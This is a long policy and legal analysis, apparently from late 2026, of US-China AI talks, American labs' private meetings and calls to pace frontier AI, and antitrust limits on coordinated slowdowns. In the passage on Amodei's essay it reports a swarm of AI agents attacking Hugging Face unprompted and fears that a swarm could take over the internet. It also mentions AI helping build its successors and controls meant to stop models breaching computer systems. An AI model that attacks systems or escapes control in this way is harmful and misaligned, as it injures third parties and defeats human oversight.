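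Research accidents are the more delicate kind to report, because explaining what went wrong may reveal what a government's laboratories are building. This is probably why Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. But the reports would also give each government some idea of how the other's most advanced work was going, which it would need before it could discuss the pace of AI development.

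### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which Beran is to lead. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

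Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times reported. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new rules. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the newspaper that the United States should take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had introduced. The presidents had met even though the complaint that derailed the Geneva talks remained.

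According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a repost of an Epoch Times article, Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day, Bessent described the presidents' unwritten understanding on military AI in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports the interview.

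Bessent gave two different standards, saying first that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Either would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations even if a human formally makes the decision. In September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

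In the same interview, Bessent, the American official in charge of the dialogue, treated the pace of development as a separate matter. He said that the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead". He described Chinese models as dangerous and argued that the best defence against them was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier".

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks, to create a channel for incidents they had not defined, and, if Bessent's account is right, to keep humans involved in some military decisions. They also expected to compare testing methods. None of this would limit how much computing power a developer may use, when it may train a model, or how it may use that model internally. A mandatory test before release could delay some products, but the governments had only discussed exchanging practices, and a company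 could keep training its next model while it waited.

Even the next round of the dialogue is hard to trace. UDN gave its date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December. The presidents could next discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

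### Chinese reasons for not slowing down

American company leaders' call in September for a slower pace was badly received in China, according to KPBS. Several senior Chinese advisers explained their objections in early December at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. They were responding to essays that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had published on 30 November.

Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI. "Development is what matters most", he said, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by SIA.ru in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He did not think China should restrict AI because of one worry or another, and wanted regulators to focus on making systems reliable and trustworthy. He made an exception for systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals.

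Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, said that scientific evidence and market conditions should determine the pace of AI development, not appeals from powerful figures with interests of their own, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. David Sacks had made much the same complaint about Amodei in Washington. Gong preferred the model of civil aviation, where safety standards and mandatory incident reports have not stopped engineers from improving aircraft.

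Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, moderated the discussion. He accepted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, had already begun, but he preferred ongoing oversight of models' behavior to slowing development. Since Xue already agrees with much of Amodei's assessment, more evidence of danger would not necessarily persuade him to support a slowdown.

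These advisers do not set policy, but official statements are consistent with what they said. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was ready to continue the dialogue and wanted a fair system of global AI governance with the United Nations in a central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). A few days later, China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) proposed that the dialogue cover the limits of AI applications, the control of systems, malicious use and emergencies. It also criticised barriers to technology and trade for raising the cost of innovation. Neither statement mentioned the pace of AI development. Chinese officials thus have a list of subjects for the dialogue and would like it to include American restrictions on chips.

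The advisers did not mention the American lead in the published accounts, but it probably matters too. Suppose American developers are a year ahead. If both countries halve their pace, Chinese developers will need two years to reach today's American level, and by then the Americans will have advanced further. If both countries instead stop at today's American level, Chinese developers will reach it in a year and the American lead will be gone. Beijing has reason to dislike the first arrangement, and Trump the second.

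A waiting period like the one Anthropic has adopted would mainly affect the leader, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. Chinese officials might therefore object to it much less than to both sides slowing by the same amount. A question as vague as whether they would agree to slow down would not reveal this difference.

### Whether to raise pace in the new channel

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, has argued for using the dialogue to explore pacing. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government and free markets, advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing. Because a first contact involves no signature, their disagreement matters more for what would follow it.

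The best argument for raising the subject is that both American camps rely on guesses about China. Opponents of a slowdown say China would race ahead, and supporters would slow down only if China did too. Asking China privately could improve on both guesses with little risk. The conversation could start from a point Chinese advisers have already accepted, Gao's exception for systems that change their own goals. That exception overlaps with the worry behind Anthropic's waiting period, that a new model might help build its successor before anyone understands it. An American official could ask what China would do about such systems without using the word "slowdown".

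Chan told The Straits Times that Trump has more room to approve discussions on AI because he is confident in the American lead. A leader who thinks he is winning has little reason to slow down, but he may also worry less that asking a question will make him look weak.

One argument against asking about a slowdown is that it could damage what the two governments have already achieved. If Chinese officials suspect a trap, as Sullivan believed they did in Geneva, they may become less willing to discuss accidents with the same Americans. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship can support. Chan himself thought any AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

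R Street's caution about signing is also reasonable given the earlier agreements that Washington came to regret. A mistake in a signed commitment to slow down would do much more harm than a mistake in an incident channel, and the commitment would need verification that neither government has described. But if Beijing knew that Washington had ruled out signing anything, Chinese officials would have no reason to reveal their real limits, and the Americans would learn less.

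The two governments could begin with less direct subjects. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest in the short term was how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them within its own system. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent said he expected. Discussing either subject would help the two sides define the problem, which they failed to do in Geneva, but Washington would not learn from it whether China would accept a delay in training.

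To find that out, someone would have to ask, but it need not be Bessent in a formal session with He. A trusted envoy could ask separately, so that an angry answer would not disrupt the incident channel. Before sending an envoy, the American government would have to decide what it wanted to know and whether it might slow down too. Trump's public position is that the United States will not slow down. An envoy who could not say whether that might change would have little to offer in return for a frank answer.

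## Private talks among American AI companies in 2026

An envoy who asked Beijing about a slowdown would also need to know what American companies would accept, because they train the models. Staff from three of them had reportedly been meeting in private since July 2026. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies were working together on safety standards, but there is very little evidence that they asked one another how far they would slow down.

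### The meetings about a standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wanted industry to provide most of the money. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Employees of the leading companies published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter the same month.

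The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were discussing a joint body before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), which relayed the story, adds that representatives below chief-executive level had met regularly since July and were still meeting in mid-September.

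On 15 September OpenAI confirmed part of this, saying that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. The July start date for the meetings still depends on unnamed sources.

OpenAI had little need to deny the story, since news of talks about safety tests does a company little harm. A leaked conversation about how long to hold back new models would have been more awkward, especially for a company about to sell shares.

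The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

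| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July | Hassabis proposes a testing body; employees publish their letter | Public |
| July onwards | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meet regularly about a joint standards body | Unnamed sources |
| 11 September | Sam Altman of OpenAI declines to "pre-announce private discussions" | On the record |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay; Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse it | Public |
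| 15 September | OpenAI says that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body | On the record |
| Late September | The three companies plan to launch the body without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Public |
| July to September | The private meetings lead to the public endorsements | A journalist's inference |

### Whether the companies discussed pace

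Stan lists three reported tasks for the new body: setting standards for testing models before release, for reporting safety incidents and for certifying outside auditors. None of these limits the pace of development, although a demanding test could delay a release. The attendees' seniority also suggests a modest agenda, because staff can draft a testing standard but only a chief executive could promise to postpone a major training run.

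There are some hints of wider talks. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reported that Altman told OpenAI employees the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and might coordinate a pause with other laboratories. It was unclear whether the others would agree. On 11 September Fortune asked him why he did not sit down with Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, to work out a joint plan. "I think that will happen," Altman said, and declined to disclose any private discussions. He may have meant talks already under way or talks he expected, but his answer makes it unlikely that the four men had a plan by then.

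Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, disclosed that Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver for coordination on safety, according to Business Today. He said the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver. Perhaps Anthropic wanted one because it hoped to discuss the pace of AI development, while OpenAI was thinking mainly of testing standards. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would fit Amodei's remark that some forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging".

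The best evidence that the companies had not exchanged frank answers about pace came on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They were arguing for shared standards, so they had a reason to stress this. But OpenAI had been talking to two of its main rivals for months, which suggests that those talks had avoided the subject or produced no answers that OpenAI could rely on.

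### The essay of 12 September and the endorsements

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about these risks, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce them.

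He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

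Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman agreed publicly an hour and a half later, according to Berkowitz. Altman also promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. That evening, Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. He was describing a limit on releases, whereas Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly.

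Exame concluded that the apparently spontaneous agreement resulted from months of private conversation. The speed of the replies fits that conclusion but does not establish it. Altman promised within a few hours to let outsiders into his company, which he would hardly have done if OpenAI had never considered the idea. But he also said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, which could explain his speed equally well. Musk replied first, though no report places his company in the meetings.

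The chief executives were also reacting to the same events. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed all of them, and four days before the essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. People in the industry told the Financial Times that Trump was unlikely to impose any restraint himself. The private meetings clearly helped to prepare the standards body, and they may have made it easier for the companies to support one another in public. However, the evidence shows only that the meetings came before the endorsements, not that they led to them.

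The link to the White House accord is even weaker. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it on 29 September, but so did Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had no reported part in the meetings. The signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so it covered the checking in his plan but not its limits on pace.

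### What the companies had done by December

By 3 December no company had announced a binding agreement with another on the pace of AI development. Anthropic had gone furthest in public by delaying training for at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he would extend the delay if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security and safety work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

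Anthropic's other measure, the 14-day wait, would gain less time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which AI reaches a critical level after six more model generations. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants for the whole industry would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

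OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". In November it published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI proposed using perplexity, along with other tests, to set its capability thresholds.

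OpenAI published information that it considered competitively sensitive, which was more convincing to rivals than another statement of support. But to compare their models, companies would need to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same units. Low perplexity also does not show whether a model is safe, which is presumably why OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor the model. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

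The companies kept releasing products in the meantime. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions new versions of OpenAI's Astra and Sol models and Google's Gemini Neon. Anthropic released new models in September and November. The model it delayed would not have reached customers for some time.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Amodei argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. He had also wanted regulation in September, but had urged companies to set standards together in the meantime because laws take time. The Indian Express'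 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes that passage.

The accord acquired a timetable on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. CNA (2026) reports these dates from the White House:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
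| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet both deadlines while training its next model as fast as it liked. But if the companies made a promise about pace, auditors and board committees could later help check it.

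### The charge of self-interest

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading laboratories a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The reported meetings give his objection some support, since three large companies were designing a body that might set standards for their smaller competitors.

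In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive offered to help set the rules. In his view, a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader and help it reassure investors who worry about accidents or regulation.

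Amodei gives a partial reply in his second essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter rules than a federal law, and that obeying the law should not shield companies from liability. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. The reply answers Gomez less well, because smaller companies might still struggle to pay for auditors and evaluators unless the rules exempted them.

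Anthropic also took up part of Sacks's challenge by delaying its model before any law required it to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic had told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October prospectus, and that its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay. It acknowledges that index funds were due to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

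The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches accepts, so a competitor could trust it more than an essay or a private assurance. The disclosure does not show how much the delay cost. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could compare the planned and actual dates if the company let them see its schedules and publish their findings.

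OpenAI's best reply to the charge of greed was its decision to put off selling shares in 2026 to concentrate on safety. Its lobbying is harder to defend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. That does not explain why it opposed the audits, and a rival judging its intentions might give the lobbying more weight than Altman's post.

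Other critics think the companies have offered too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants American developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious, and then to seek an international deal. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, American companies might be able to slow down together without losing their lead, but if Lifland is right, they would also need China's agreement.

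## Whether competing AI companies may lawfully discuss a slowdown

American AI companies may share safety research, and each may slow down on its own. They may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. But if they agreed among themselves to slow down, they could be sued and could well lose. Even a private question about slowing down from one chief executive to another carries some legal risk.

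The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Justice Department enforces it and prosecutes serious violations as crimes. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. The companies could therefore face lawsuits even if a friendly administration declined to enforce the law.

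### What counts as an agreement

Plaintiffs in a Section 1 case must show an agreement, but it need not be written or even spoken. The Supreme Court looks for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Rivals who merely watch one another and behave alike have not agreed, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the court held that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour. Plaintiffs therefore look for private meetings shortly before the companies changed course, exchanges of confidential plans, or steps that would have hurt a company had it acted alone.

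The last kind of evidence is awkward for AI companies, because their leaders have said publicly that no company can realistically slow down alone. If several companies slowed down at once, a plaintiff could argue that each must have known the others would.

The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two cases about casino hotels that used the same pricing software. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived the claims against the Atlantic City hotels. The plaintiffs had alleged that each hotel knew its rivals were supplying private data and that the hotels largely followed the software's recommendations. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, though the arguments differed. An outside body that collected each AI company's training plans and recommended a pace could raise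 the same issue.

A company's own policy can also turn into an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help.

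### Outright condemnation and the rule of reason

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements between competitors to limit output are another. Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows harm to competition, the defendants answer with a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved that benefit in a less restrictive way.

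*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court might see a coordinated pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself and highest if the companies make a formal agreement. Felstead thinks it is easier to defend an arrangement in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. He adds that the features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement.

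Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction.

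*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes for the rule against output limits, leaves some further room for argument. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist without some common rules. AI companies would find it hard to make the same claim, since they already sell models without a joint pause.

### The risk in asking privately

Secrecy protects diplomats, but in an antitrust case it can suggest that the participants knew they were doing something wrong. A cover story or a hotel side entrance, both useful in the Oman talks, would make a meeting between competitors look worse. Plaintiffs can demand emails, calendars and messages, and can question executives under oath. An executive who destroys records may be committing a separate crime.

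A rival may also have reason to report the approach. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, phoned Howard Putnam, the head of Braniff, and proposed that both airlines raise their fares by 20 per cent. Putnam recorded the call, and the Justice Department obtained the tape. Putnam had not agreed, so there was no conspiracy under Section 1, but an appeals court held that Crandall's offer could amount to attempted monopolisation.

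The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also pursue an offer that nobody accepted, even a public one. In 2006 the marketing company Valassis settled FTC charges that it had used a conference call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. The earlier rule for deciding whether to approach a rival depends partly on the chance of exposure and the loss it would cause, and such cases raise both.

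Both offers concerned prices, and each was more clearly an offence than a similar offer about safety would be. Executives take less legal risk if they discuss what law to ask for, because the courts protect companies that petition the government together, including in private. Anthropic and OpenAI could lawfully prepare a joint proposal for a mandatory 60-day wait after training. The protection would not cover a side agreement to start waiting before Congress had voted.

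### The American carmakers' pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their cooperation on equipment to control air pollution. The companies had researched it together since the 1950s and shared their patents without royalties. They presented this as a way to reduce smog sooner. The government alleged that the cooperation had removed their reason to compete, because no company could gain an advantage by being first.

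According to the complaint, the carmakers agreed to install new devices only on dates they all accepted, and tried several times to delay installation. In 1964 they aimed to put off exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers installed their own on the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, through a consent decree, which is a negotiated court order. The decree barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls, restricted their exchanges of confidential technical information and made them license the shared patents without royalties. Because there was no trial, no court decided at what point the joint research had become unlawful.

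An agreed waiting period for AI models would resemble the carmakers' alleged timetable, since it would be meant to stop any company from gaining by going first. But the government accused the carmakers of holding back equipment that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be protecting the public by holding back their own most valuable products. That difference might persuade a prosecutor not to bring a case. It would count for less in a private suit, because Section 1 protects competition, and an AI pause would restrict competition in the companies' main product, while the carmakers kept competing to sell cars.

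### The German carmakers' AdBlue tanks

European Union law forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing to restrict competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

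Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies held regular technical meetings on the system, and the Commission did not object to much of their cooperation, including standardising the filler neck, setting quality standards for the liquid and developing software together.

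Between 2009 and 2014, however, they also agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of average consumption. Each company then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, though all had the technology to do so. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because it had never punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

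For AI companies, a common format for incident reports would be like the filler neck, and a common limit on computing power or a common waiting period like the tank size. Engineers could easily move from the first kind of topic to the second in a single meeting. For example, they might start by comparing how long a safety test takes and end by discussing how long each company would delay its next model.

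Unlike the carmakers, who assured one another that nobody would do more than the legal minimum, AI companies would be promising to do more than the law requires. That could help them under EU law, which allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, if the restrictions are indispensable. But companies sound each other out to reduce uncertainty about what rivals will do, and the Commission treated that reduction as harm to competition. The EU's highest court has also held that a single meeting can be enough to infringe competition law. An American waiver would not bind the Commission.

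### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

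Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Sam Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. On this reasoning, a company weakens its position by publicly asking whether its conduct is lawful.

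Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the suit alleges the coordination began in July, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about competitive pressure. The statement seems to be the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but employees signed that letter, and their signatures are weak evidence of what their employers agreed to.

The public replies in September do not provide much evidence either. "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to any delay. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators is more specific, but admitting them would not limit output. The three companies' work on safety standards is the best evidence of cooperation in the case, but antitrust officials say that kind of conduct is lawful. The plaintiffs would probably need the companies' internal records to connect it to a slowdown.

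The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. If, hypothetically, 50 million people paid $20 a month and an unlawful slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5 per cent for six months, the loss would be $300 million, or $900 million after tripling. The real loss would be hard to prove. The Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because those plaintiffs offered no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available.

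The plaintiffs accuse the companies of taking a "shortcut", in which collective restraint replaces each company's responsibility for its own products. They do not say that the safety concerns are false, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Under the rule of reason, their complaint would become the argument that each company could make its own models safe without an agreement.

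The latest reported ruling is procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The refusal does not settle whether there was an agreement or whether it would have been unlawful. The case can still affect what companies do in the meantime, since a plaintiff could describe even a unilateral delay, such as Anthropic's in November, as one company carrying out its part of an agreement.

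### The argument over a waiver

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He did not think officials had to take part. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A law that protected conversations about the pace of AI development would not necessarily protect a resulting agreement.

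A legal commentary on Mondaq collects reactions from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and other officials. Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that large companies would use both to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division at that time, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

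Kanter is probably right about testing and incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models in 2025, and the later talks about a standards body went ahead without a waiver. His answer is less useful to a company that wants to ask a rival how long it would delay a training run. Mondaq distinguishes technical safety information from discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation, which come closer to what antitrust law forbids.

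Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said anybody at a frontier laboratory who had a concern "would get a meeting". The department was also considering new guidance. A company could therefore raise concerns before acting, but a meeting would not give it permission to act or prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

### Lawful routes and their confidentiality

A company that wants more certainty than a meeting can give could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes the conduct it proposes, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The letter covers only future conduct, so it would not settle whether earlier talks were legal. The process can be quick. In 2020 the department promised answers within seven days for pandemic-related projects. However, the department publishes the request and its reply. A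 company can ask it to withhold sensitive supporting material.

Guidance would be less intrusive because companies would not have to describe their plans to anyone. Woodward has alluded to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement did not cover prices, output or business plans. A version for AI could cover newly discovered vulnerabilities and attacks by rogue agents, but it would have to go much further to cover the pace of AI development. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson dissented from the withdrawal, so he may not object to guidance even though he dislikes the idea of an exemption.

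Congress could offer stronger protection. A 1984 law on joint research, later extended to production, requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses for companies that notify the government. The government then publishes the participants' names and the project's general aims. Felstead notes that the law excludes agreements to restrict output, and he suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions tied to specific dangers. Another model is a 2015 law that exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust liability. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring.

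The government could also bring the companies together, though an official's presence would not by itself make their agreement legal. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, and those who follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure for medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials must give public notice, chair the meetings and keep records, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less restrictive of competition would work. Nobody has tested whether a law meant to secure supplies for national defence could support an agreement to produce less.

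| Route | What it protects | How much stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Proposed conduct, from action by the Justice Department while its view holds | Little, since the request and reply become public |
| Guidance on the 2014 model | Sharing technical safety information, from action by the agencies; courts may find it persuasive | Most, unless someone sues and obtains records |
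| Exemption by statute | Whatever talks or agreements Congress names, including from private suits | Depends on the notice that Congress requires |
| Statutory duty to pause | Compliance with the duty | The limits are public, but companies can keep their preparations private |
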